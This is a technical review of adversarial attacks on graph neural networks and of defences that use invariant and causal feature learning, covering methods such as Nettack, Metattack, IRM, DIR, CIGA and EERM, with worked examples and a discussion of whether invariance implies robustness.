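# Invariant and causal feature learning as a defence against adversarial changes to graph data

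## Graph neural networks, attacks and causal diagrams

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Each node usually carries attributes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the attributes record which words each paper contains. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models that make predictions from graphs. Their uses include detecting fraud and predicting whether a new compound is toxic.

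Small, deliberate changes to a graph can make graph neural networks fail. *IDEA* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring, where a fraudster tries to get a loan by adding fake connections to customers with good credit. One proposed defence trains the model to rely on invariant features, which predict the label in the same way in every environment (a setting or data source with its own distribution over graphs and labels), in the hope that an attacker cannot disturb that relation. This defence draws on research into attacks on graph models and into causal inference, and understanding it requires some background in both.

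### How a graph neural network computes

In node classification, the model receives one graph with labels on some of its nodes and predicts labels for the rest, for example the topics of papers. In graph classification, it receives many graphs, such as molecules, and predicts one label for each.

Both tasks rest on message passing. In a graph of five papers, A to E, each paper could have one attribute, a score that is positive when its vocabulary leans towards machine learning and negative when it leans towards biology. In one round of message passing, every node combines its neighbours' values with its own. The simplest rule is a plain average. If paper C has the score 2 and its neighbours A, B and D have 1, 3 and −2, C's new value is (2 + 1 + 3 − 2) / 4 = 1.

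| Paper | Score | Neighbours | After one round | After one round, with a false edge C–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B, C | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | A, C | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | A, B, D | 1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | C, E | −3 | −3 |
| E | −9 | D | −5.5 | −3 |

A classifier that uses the sign of the average labels C as machine learning. If someone adds a false citation between C and E, C's average becomes (2 + 1 + 3 − 2 − 9) / 5 = −1 and its label flips, although its own words have not changed. After a second round of averaging, A's value is 1 instead of 1.67, even though the attacker changed neither A nor any of its edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, describe this spread of information as both a core strength of such models and a major vulnerability.

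Real networks add trainable weights. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual test subject in this literature, computes each layer as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

where row *i* of $H^{(l)}$ holds the current values of node *i*, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The matrix $\hat{A}$ does the mixing. It gives the message from node *j* to node *i* a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where *d* is a node's number of edges plus one, so in the example A's message to C would have the weight 0.29 where the plain average gave it 0.25. Two layers are the most common choice. For graph classification a final step, the read-out, merges all node values into one, often by averaging again. The five clean values above would give −0.7.

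*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, while a two-layer network without access to the edges reached 55.9%. A defence that ignored the edges would be immune to false ones but would lose that gain in accuracy.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's

An attacker wants the model's predictions to be as wrong as possible after a limited number of changes. Tao and colleagues write this, for a graph *G*, as

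$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_i, Y_i\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta}(G_{\text{train}})_i, Y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters θ, $Y_i$ is the correct label of node *i*, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The attacker picks the altered graph $\hat{G}$ from $\mathcal{B}(G)$, the set of graphs within the perturbation budget, which limits how many edges, nodes or attributes may change. The defender faces the same quantity from the other side and looks for parameters whose worst case is as mild as possible:

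$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\hat{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})_i, Y_i\big)$$

The term $G_{\text{train}}$ in the first formula distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input after it has trained on the clean graph, so $G_{\text{train}} = G$. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the altered graph, so $G_{\text{train}} = \hat{G}$. Every change the attacker considers then also changes the trained parameters, which makes good poisoning attacks harder to compute.

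Papers differ in how they define a small change to a graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on graphs with attributes, limits the number of changes, counting each flipped attribute and each added or removed edge as one. Later work often sets the limit as a share of all edges. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a citation network, is 798 changes, while the average paper there has 5.68 neighbours. An attacker allowed that many changes can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes, and it is doubtful that their original labels would still be correct. Gosch and colleagues therefore also limit the changes around each node.

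Even an attacker with a tiny budget has a very large number of possible changes to search. The version of the Cora citation network that Tao and colleagues use has 2,485 papers, so an attacker could flip the edge between any of about 3.1 million pairs, and there are roughly 2 × 10³⁰ ways to flip five edges. Attacks differ mostly in how they shorten this search.

### Kinds of attack

Many attacks add or remove edges between existing nodes, and some also alter those nodes' attributes. Node injection instead attaches new nodes without changing the original graph, much like opening fake accounts on a social network. The budget then limits the number of new nodes and how many edges each may have. Injection is often the more plausible threat because few real attackers can rewrite other people's links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) raises this caution about the whole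 field. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, against a fixed, simplified GNN with no defence, the best injection attack can do at least as much damage as the best modification attack, with an equal or smaller budget. This is because the attacker can route each false edge through a new node and then tune that node's attributes at will. But the tuning makes the new node unlike its neighbours, so a defence that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes removes most of the threat. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an attack that also rewards similarity between new nodes and their neighbours, and it got past such defences.

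Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically the training data and labels but not the model, and so attacks a substitute model, expecting the damage to carry over to the real one. Usage varies, however: Tao and colleagues apply "gray-box" to an attacker who knows only the model's input and output, which other authors would call black-box. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence deletes edges between dissimilar papers, for example, an adaptive attacker adds only edges between similar ones. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, treat adaptive attacks as the proper test of any defence, a standard that matters later for the tests of IDEA.

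Four attacks recur in the experiments:

- Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, goes after one node at a time. It uses a simplified GCN as the substitute and repeatedly makes the single change that most favours a wrong label, while a statistical test keeps the distribution of node degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges) close to the original.
- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, poisons the graph to lower accuracy overall. It calculates how the loss after training would respond to each edge, by differentiating through the whole training run of a substitute model, and flips the most harmful edge first.
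- PGD, short for projected gradient descent, comes in its graph form from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. It lets every possible edge change take a value between 0 and 1, adjusts all the values together within the budget, then treats them as probabilities, draws several sets of whole changes and keeps the worst. (The attack that Tao and colleagues list as PGD injects nodes instead.)
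- TDGIA, an injection attack from Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, first selects existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, links new nodes to them, and then optimises the new nodes' attributes.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 453,000 experiments, is the best guide to the current state of the field. The attacks were mostly gray-box and targeted nodes that the model had classified correctly. By changing one edge on Cora, the optimised evasion attacks made an undefended GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of targets, compared with 13% for a crude attack that chose edges by degree and attributes alone. Against GNNGuard, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, the optimised attacks succeeded on 7% or 8% of targets and the crude attack on 6%.

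Nodes of high degree were much harder to fool. The averaging example suggests why. The false neighbour of C had a weight of one fifth, but on a paper with 50 neighbours it would have had one fifty-second. High degree helps an attacker who controls a node's attributes, however, because the node passes the change on to more neighbours. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that in a GCN without its non-linear steps, the most damaging change to the attributes gives each node a share proportional to the square root of its degree (plus one).

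### The established families of defence

The first family cleans the graph before or during training. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes whose attributes overlap too little, and ProGNN learns a corrected set of edges along with the model. In the five-paper graph, a rule that cut every edge between papers whose scores have opposite signs would remove the false edge C–E, but also the genuine edge C–D. Ngo and colleagues report that GNNGuard, which applies a similar filter inside the model, pruned every edge of one dataset in which linked nodes tend to differ.

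Robust aggregation leaves the graph unchanged but changes how a node combines its messages, so that a few extreme ones have less influence. Soft-Median, one such method, replaces the average with a smoothed median. For paper C under attack, the five values are −9, −2, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is −1 but their median is 1, so using the median keeps the label from changing.

Adversarial training tackles the min-max problem directly by attacking the current model at each step, then updating its parameters on the altered graph. Xu and colleagues introduced an early version for GNNs and reported better robustness with no loss of accuracy on clean data. Gosch and colleagues later traced most of that gain to the experimental setup. The benchmark was transductive, so the training graph already contained the test nodes without their labels, and the procedure gave those nodes provisional labels from a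 model trained on the clean graph. A model can do well in this setting by memorising the clean graph, which does not help on new nodes. When Gosch and colleagues used unseen test nodes and a more flexible architecture, adversarial training did produce a large improvement.

Each family of defences depends on an assumption about the attack. Cleaning and robust aggregation assume that false edges look different from true ones, and adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks used in training. Tao and colleagues found that defences of all three kinds lost accuracy under attacks that broke these assumptions. They turned to causal features, which determine the label in an assumed causal model, because they wanted a defence that would work against any attack.

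### Causal diagrams and mutual information

A causal diagram draws variables as points and puts an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a car will not start. A flat battery can cause this, and so can an empty tank. A flat battery also dims the headlights:

dim headlights ← flat battery → car fails to start ← empty tank

Dim headlights and a failure to start tend to occur together because a weak battery causes both. But once a mechanic has tested the battery, the headlights give no further information about whether the car will start. Dim headlights and a failure to start are therefore conditionally independent given the state of the battery.

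The failure to start is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and here conditioning has the reverse effect. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery, one in ten, independently, has an empty tank, and a car fails to start exactly when at least one of these is true. Among all cars, the fuel gauge reading is unrelated to the state of the battery. Among cars that fail to start, 53% have a flat battery, but the chance is 100% if the tank is full and 10% if it is empty. Conditioning on failure to start therefore makes two independent causes dependent. The dependence extends to the headlights, since among these cars dim headlights make an empty tank less likely. The rules for reading such facts off a diagram are called d-separation.

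Tao and colleagues draw an attacked graph in the same form:

label ← causal feature → observed neighbourhood ← perturbation ← attack domain

An attack domain is a group of attacked examples that training treats as one environment. The collider is the observed neighbourhood, which is a node and its surroundings as the model receives them. The label and the attack domain are associated given the neighbourhood, but independent given the causal feature. This independence holds only because the diagram has no arrow from the attack to the causal feature or the label, which is an assumption about attackers.

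Researchers turn independence into something a computer can optimise by using mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The mutual information between battery and tank is zero across all cars and about 0.75 bits among those that fail to start. Conditional mutual information, written *I*(*Y*; *D* | *Z*), averages this quantity over the possible values of a third variable *Z*. If *Y* is the label, *D* is the attack domain and *Z* is the features a model has extracted, a value of zero means that once the features are known, the kind of attack gives no further information about the label.

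## What makes a feature invariant, causal or spurious

The condition *I*(*Y*; *D* | *Z*) = 0 becomes the general definition of invariance when *D* stands for any kind of environment, not only an attack domain. If Φ(*X*) is the feature that a model extracts from an input *X*, and *E* is the environment, the feature is invariant when

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P(Y \mid \Phi(X)=z, E=e) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X)=z) \ \text{ for all } e, z$$

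Suppose two laboratories test molecules for toxicity, and half of each laboratory's molecules are toxic. Every molecule has one of two functional groups (small clusters of atoms with a characteristic chemistry) and one of two scaffolds (the molecule's core framework). The functional group indicates the correct label for 75% of molecules in both laboratories. The scaffold indicates it for 90% in the first laboratory and 80% in the second, perhaps because they use different suppliers. Among molecules with the same label, the functional group and the scaffold vary independently.

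Here the functional group is invariant and the scaffold is spurious. A model trained on the pooled data will rely on the scaffold, because the scaffold predicts the correct label for 85% of molecules. In a third laboratory where the scaffold predicted the correct label for only 10% of molecules, that model would have a 90% error rate, while a model that relied on the functional group would still have an error rate of only 25%.

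A feature can be invariant even if it is more common in some places than others. A laboratory might test mostly molecules with the suspicious functional group, and the feature would still be invariant if 75% of them were toxic. In the terms of *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an invariant feature may undergo a covariate shift, which changes the inputs, but not a concept shift, which changes the relation between inputs and labels.

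A feature can also be invariant but useless. For example, a model that ignores the molecule and always outputs "50%" satisfies the definition in both laboratories. Methods therefore add a sufficiency condition, which requires the feature to keep as much information about the label as possible.

### Invariant risk minimisation and its limits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the definition into a training method, IRM. It looks for a feature on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

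$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is the classifier that turns the feature into a prediction. The best classifier must get both the direction and the confidence of its predictions right. In this example, toxic is coded as +1, harmless as −1, and the loss is squared error. The best prediction from the scaffold is ±0.8 in the first laboratory and ±0.6 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The best prediction from the functional group is ±0.5 in both.

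This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by *w* = 1 and adds a penalty wherever a slightly different multiplier would lower the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

With half the squared error as the loss, a model that outputs ±*c* according to the scaffold has gradients *c*(*c* − 0.8) and *c*(*c* − 0.6), which are both zero only when *c* = 0. If it outputs ±*c* according to the functional group instead, both gradients are *c*(*c* − 0.5), so *c* = 0.5 removes the penalty. A large λ therefore favours the functional group.

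The percentages in this example come from a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, with shape as the invariant feature and colour as the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran the test in *ZIN* and measured accuracy on images whose colour was misleading 90% of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.5% and IRM reached 66.4%, against a ceiling of about 75%.

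Results on slightly different data were less encouraging. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no features and changed the proportions. The invariant feature was now right 90% of the time everywhere, and the spurious one 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. They calculated these losses:

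| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment, spurious feature right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier as classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact form of IRM works as intended, but the simplified form that underlies IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training. Its check detects only errors that rescaling all the predictions would correct, and some predictors that use the spurious feature pass it. Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is extremely fragile when the data are a finite sample.

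*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model IRM recovers the invariant features only if the training environments outnumber the dimensions of the environment-dependent features. Complex data will usually have far too few environments to meet this condition. With too few, some predictor that uses only environment-dependent features has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. For non-linear data, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data, but is wrong on almost every example once the environment-dependent correlations reverse. These results extend to methods that penalise differences in loss between environments, as two of the graph methods below, DIR and EERM, do.

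### A stable feature need not be a cause

Arjovsky and colleagues connected invariance to causation using an idealised set of environments. The set includes every environment that can be created by intervening on variables other than the label without changing the average effect of the label's causes. Across this set, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes. Real training data cover a small part of the set, where a feature that does not cause the label can still have a perfectly stable relationship with it.

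Suppose a model predicts whether an account in a payment network is fraudulent from whether customers have reversed payments to it. Fraud causes reversals, not the other way round. In two countries, 10% of accounts are fraudulent, and customers reverse payments to 80% of fraudulent accounts and 5% of honest ones. An account with reversals is then fraudulent with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64% in both countries, so the feature is invariant across them but not causal. In a third country with the same reversal rates, where only 1% of accounts are fraudulent, the probability falls to 14%. A fraudster could also prevent reversals by refunding unhappy customers before they complain, and the account would still be fraudulent.

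The data may not show whether a feature causes the label or the label causes the feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues let the label generate the invariant features in their model, but note that the features could equally be viewed as causes of the label. The molecule data can also be generated in either direction. Lin and colleagues pick the invariant feature first and let it determine the label 75% of the time, whereas Kamath and colleagues pick the label first and let the feature copy it 75% of the time. Because both classes are equally common, the two procedures give identical probabilities, even though the feature is a cause of the label only in Lin and colleagues' procedure.

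Conversely, a cause is not invariant if its mechanism changes, as when one country redefines fraud. A milder case appears in the first example of Arjovsky and colleagues, which has a numerical label:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

The noise in *Y* has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For a given value of the cause $X_1$, the average of *Y* is the same in both environments but the spread differs, so *Y* is not independent of the environment given $X_1$. $X_1$ still meets IRM's condition, which requires only equal averages. For a yes-or-no label, the two conditions are equivalent. Ordinary regression on both variables gives $X_2$, an effect of *Y*, a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, which leaves weights of only 0.09 and 0.05 for $X_1$.

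Researchers differ on how invariant and causal features are related. Lin and colleagues observe that "invariant feature" has no single definition in the literature and reserve the term for direct causes. Ma (2024), in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*, separates invariant learning, which need not start from causal inference, from methods that begin with an explicit causal diagram. Several graph methods combine the two by assuming a diagram in which the invariant part is the cause and then searching for whatever is invariant.

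### Causal subgraphs in whole graphs

For graph classification, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, assume that a hidden variable *C* generates the causal subgraph $G_c$ and a hidden variable *S* generates the rest, $G_s$. The environment affects *S* but not *C*. Their method, CIGA, allows for two ways in which *S* can become correlated with the label:

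- Fully informative causal part: label ← *C* → *S* ← environment
- Partially informative causal part: *C* → label → *S* ← environment

If the causal part *C* is fully informative, *S* adds nothing about the label once *C* is known. If *C* is only partially informative, *S* depends on the label itself and can help predict it when *C* leaves it uncertain. This is the case for the molecules. In the pooled data, a molecule with the suspicious functional group has a 75% chance of being toxic, which rises to 94% if the scaffold also looks suspicious. A model trained for accuracy will therefore use the scaffold no matter how much data it has. If the scaffold depended on the functional group rather than on toxicity, it would add nothing, though a model could still use a piece of the scaffold in place of an equally informative piece of the functional group.

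DIR, the method of Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, looks for the causal subgraph by cutting graphs up and recombining them. One GNN gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. The edges with the highest scores (the top 40%, for example) form the estimated causal subgraph, and the rest go into a store of non-causal parts. DIR then combines each estimated causal subgraph with non-causal parts from other graphs and keeps the label that came with the causal subgraph. Attaching a given part *s* imitates the intervention do(*S* = *s*), which sets *S* to *s* regardless of its usual causes, and so creates an artificial environment. Training minimises

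$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda \, \text{Var}_s(R_s)$$

where $R_s$ is the loss with part *s* attached. A model that really relies on the causal subgraph should do equally well whatever the attachment. During training, a second classifier receives only the non-causal part, and its output adjusts the main prediction to compensate for shortcuts. At test time DIR uses the prediction from the causal subgraph alone.

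However, an invariant rule can have different losses in different environments. In the regression example, the correct rule (predict $X_1$) has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a variance penalty would count against it. DIR also builds its environments from the model's estimate of which part is causal. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when the model swaps the causal and spurious parts. If the model mistakes the scaffold for the causal part, each scaffold keeps its label and receives a random functional group. In the recombined data, the functional group matches the label 50% of the time and the scaffold 85%, so the procedure has removed the relation between functional group and label that it was meant to isolate.

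CIGA does not create environments. Ideally, it would maximise $I(\hat{G}_c; Y)$, the information that the extracted subgraph gives about the label, subject to $\hat{G}_c \perp E$. This constraint is stricter than invariance because it requires the subgraph to be equally common in every environment. It is reasonable only because the causal model has no arrow from the environment to *C*.

Since the environments are unknown, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replace the constraint with similarity within a class. Two toxic molecules from different laboratories should have similar causal subgraphs, while the rest of each molecule varies. The first version of the method, CIGAv1, extracts subgraphs of a fixed size that maximise

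$$I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

where $\tilde{G}_c$ comes from another graph with the same label. In practice, training pulls the representations of subgraphs from one class together and pushes those from different classes apart. CIGAv2 removes the fixed size. It also maximises $I(\hat{G}_s; Y)$, the information in the remainder, on condition that the remainder is no more informative than the extracted subgraph. This gives the model a reason to leave predictive but spurious pieces in the remainder.

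Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that both objectives yield a model with the best possible worst-case loss across environments. The proof requires, among other things, that

$$H(C \mid Y) \leq H(S \mid Y)$$

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Within a class, the causal part must vary no more than the spurious part does. The pooled molecules break this rule: given the label, the functional group has 0.81 bits of uncertainty and the scaffold only 0.61. As Chen, Bian and colleagues show, the objective then favours the spurious subgraph.

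Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, identify a weakness in CIGAv2. They split the information that the causal and spurious subgraphs give about the label into what is unique to each, what both contain (redundant information) and what emerges only from combining them. When the causal subgraph is fully informative, the true spurious subgraph has no unique information. But maximising $I(\hat{G}_s; Y)$ rewards unique information in the estimated spurious subgraph $\hat{G}_s$, which can come only from misplaced pieces of the causal subgraph. Their method, RIG, maximises only the redundant information, alternating between estimating it and training the model to increase it.

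### Artificial environments for single nodes

For node classification, *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) divides the graph into ego-graphs, each containing a node and its neighbours within a set number of steps. It assumes that every ego-graph contains a feature *r* that satisfies the invariance condition, *p*(*y* | *r*, *e*) = *p*(*y* | *r*), and determines the label up to independent noise.

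A small linear example motivates their method, EERM. The task is to predict a paper's research area, which the model treats as a number. The label is the average of an invariant attribute (the publication venue) over the paper and its neighbours, plus noise. A second attribute, the citation index, depends on the labels and on the environment. The correct weights for the two attributes are 1 and 0, but ordinary training gives

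$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ² measures how much the environment's effect on the citation index varies. With σ² = 1 the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and if the environments hardly differ, both approach 1/2. Spurious features are thus most tempting when the training data give little sign that they are unstable.

Minimising the variance of the loss across environments forces $\theta_2$ to 0, but the variance is then zero for any value of $\theta_1$. Wu, Yan and colleagues state that this minimisation gives the correct weights, but the average loss is also needed to set $\theta_1$ to 1. The full objective includes both terms.

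To obtain environments from one graph, EERM trains several graph editors alongside the GNN. Each editor *k* adds and deletes edges within a limit and produces an altered graph $G^k$. The editors choose their changes to maximise the variance of the GNN's losses, while the GNN minimises

$$\text{Var}_k\big(L(G^k, Y)\big) + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(G^k, Y)$$

An edge is either present or absent, so the editors cannot adjust it gradually. They learn by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning technique.

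The scheme resembles adversarial training, and Wu, Yan and colleagues took the idea of editing edges from research on adversarial robustness. The editors, however, are trained to make the losses as unequal as possible, which need not produce the most damaging edits. Every edited graph keeps its original labels, so EERM assumes that the edits do not change the correct answers.

Wu, Yan and colleagues prove that the average-loss term promotes sufficiency and the variance term promotes invariance, and that a feature with both properties solves the problem of unseen environments. The proof assumes that the relation between the label and everything else in the ego-graph can change arbitrarily between environments. Editing edges cannot produce every such change. For example, it leaves intact a spurious link between a paper's own words and its topic.

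Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, question whether invariance is the right target for single nodes. They argue that message passing mixes each node with its neighbours so thoroughly that an invariant subgraph for one node is hard to isolate. Dividing a graph into environments can also introduce artificial shifts, they argue, and demanding the same invariance everywhere can suppress local structure that helps to tell classes apart. CGRL instead splits each node's representation into a part shared by nodes of the same class and a part that reflects interference from other classes, then trains the model to make classes compact and keep them separate. As evidence of the problem, Lu, Yang and colleagues trained models on the high-degree nodes of Cora, with low-degree nodes as the shifted data, and found that the mutual information between representations and labels fluctuated during training.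 This shows instability, but not that spurious features caused it. Compact classes do not prove invariance either, since a spurious feature that closely tracks the class would also produce them.

### What the data cannot decide without environment labels

Of the 28 graph methods that Ma compares, only one uses known environment labels. The others infer environments, create them or do without. Lin and colleagues showed why this is a serious problem, using an example that fits the molecules exactly. Suppose someone has pooled the data from the two laboratories and lost the record of which molecule came from where. At least two histories are possible:

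| Share of molecules for which the feature is right | If the functional group is invariant | If the scaffold is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional group, laboratory 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Functional group, laboratory 2 | 75% | 70% |
| Scaffold, laboratory 1 | 90% | 85% |
| Scaffold, laboratory 2 | 80% | 85% |
| Functional group, pooled | 75% | 75% |
| Scaffold, pooled | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical under both histories: both features are right for 63.75% of molecules, only the scaffold for 21.25%, only the functional group for 11.25% and neither for 3.75%. No algorithm can tell from these numbers which feature is invariant, and more pooled data would not help. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled distribution, a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same data.

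They confirmed the point with a second version of the coloured digits, in which colour was invariant and shape spurious. EIIL, a method that infers environments from the errors of an ordinary model, scored 67.2% on the original version and 17.8% on the new one. IRM with the true environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL did well on the original because its built-in bias happened to suit that dataset.

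Their remedy, ZIN, uses additional information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded, to learn how to sort the examples into environments. It chooses the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible and trains the model against that division. Chen, Bian and colleagues object that such information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that checking whether it meets ZIN's requirements takes further assumptions.

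They instead identified two conditions on the environments. Under variation sufficiency, the relation between any spurious subgraph and the label must differ between at least two training environments. Without this variation, even environment labels do not help. If the scaffold had predicted the label correctly for 85% of molecules in both laboratories, comparing the laboratories could not have exposed it as spurious. Under variation consistency, the same subgraph, causal or spurious, must have the stronger link to the label in every environment. This excludes a case where the causal subgraph predicts the label correctly 80% of the time everywhere, while the spurious one does so 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Both would be correct 80% of the time in the pooled data, and nothing would distinguish them.

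Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed in general if either condition fails. But meeting both conditions does not guarantee success. Under either history in the table, the spurious feature varies between laboratories, and the scaffold has the stronger link to the label in both laboratories. Both histories therefore satisfy both conditions, yet they produce the same pooled data, so any algorithm will be wrong about one of them.

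Their own method, GALA, trains an assistant model in the usual way and separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. With the molecules, the assistant follows the scaffold, so the scaffold predicts the class correctly for every molecule in one set and incorrectly for every molecule in the other. The functional group predicts it correctly for 75% of the molecules in each set. GALA then extracts the subgraph that graphs of the same class have most in common across the two sets, which is the functional group. This is correct if the functional group is invariant, but the data would be the same if the scaffold were invariant, and GALA would then be wrong to extract the functional group. The formal guarantee excludes this case through a third condition, roughly that the spurious subgraphs in the two sets have nothing in common beyond the label, but this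 condition cannot be confirmed from the pooled data.

The same limit applies to RIG and to any other method that receives only pooled graphs and their labels. A defender who creates environments by attacking the graph has an advantage because they know which attack produced each example. The hard part is then variation sufficiency, which requires the training attacks to disturb every spurious feature that a later attacker might exploit.

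## Whether stability across environments implies resistance to attack

If the attacks used in training disturb every spurious feature, the model will at best learn to rely on the invariant feature, and an attacker can then change that feature. A feature may be stable across laboratories or years without having been tested against an attacker who studies the model and picks the most damaging edit.

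The argument for invariant defences has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The causal feature fixes the label.
2. An attack leaves the causal feature, and its relation to the label, intact.
3. Training recovers the causal feature.
4. The trained model can still read the causal feature from the attacked graph.
5. Therefore the model's prediction survives the attack.

Tao and colleagues assert the first two premises directly. Ma argues more generally that attacked examples come from a distribution outside the training data, so resisting them resembles generalising to a new environment. Ma adds that causal work on robustness is rare.

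The hope that causal models would resist attack predates their use on graphs. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) hypothesises that when a model predicts an effect from its cause, adversarial examples (inputs altered to produce a wrong prediction) "should be impossible, or at least harder to find". *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) keeps only the weaker claim, that they should be harder to find, and adds in a footnote that attacks may still exploit errors in the model's approximation of the causal mechanism. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes a similar conjecture for the opposite case, in which labels generate features. Citation networks fit that case better, since a paper's topic influences which papers it cites. All three claims are conjectures, and the experiments behind the first two concern images.

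### Hidden causes and recorded traces

The premises mean different things depending on where the causal feature is. Tao and colleagues treat it as a hidden variable. In their credit-scoring example, it is a person's financial situation, which determines both the credit score and the recorded data, such as personal attributes and friendships. The first two premises are then easy to accept, because fake friendships do not change anyone's finances. But the model receives only the recorded data, which the attacker edits, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise.

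DIR, CIGA and similar methods instead place the causal feature in the graph itself, as a subgraph. Both the model and the attacker then have direct access to it, and the second premise fails once the perturbation budget covers an edge of that subgraph. The argument is sound only if all four premises hold for the same feature. An easy mistake is to consider the hidden cause when judging whether an attack can change the feature, but the visible subgraph when judging whether a model can observe it.

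Even the first premise usually holds only up to noise, as the functional group in the molecule example showed.

The best case for the second premise comes from research on people who adapt to a scoring rule. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes a lender that scores applicants on their current debt and their address. Applicants can raise their scores by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay, or by moving to an affluent neighbourhood, which probably does not. If the lender uses only causal features, applicants can raise their scores only by becoming better borrowers. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) treat each adaptation as an intervention in a causal model. They call it improvement if it raises the true label, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the label.

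This defence works against people who have to act in the real world, but someone who can edit the lender's files can lower the recorded debt without paying anything. Repayment depends on the real debt, not on the number in the file. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states more generally that changes to a set of features can be pure gaming only if none of those features is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. Most attack experiments on graphs keep the original labels after every edit (a later section covers edits that alter the correct answer), so they treat every edge and attribute that the attacker may edit as a non-cause. A model that used only causes, in this strict sense, would have to ignore everything the attacker may edit, which would leave it with no input if the attacker may edit both edges and attributes.

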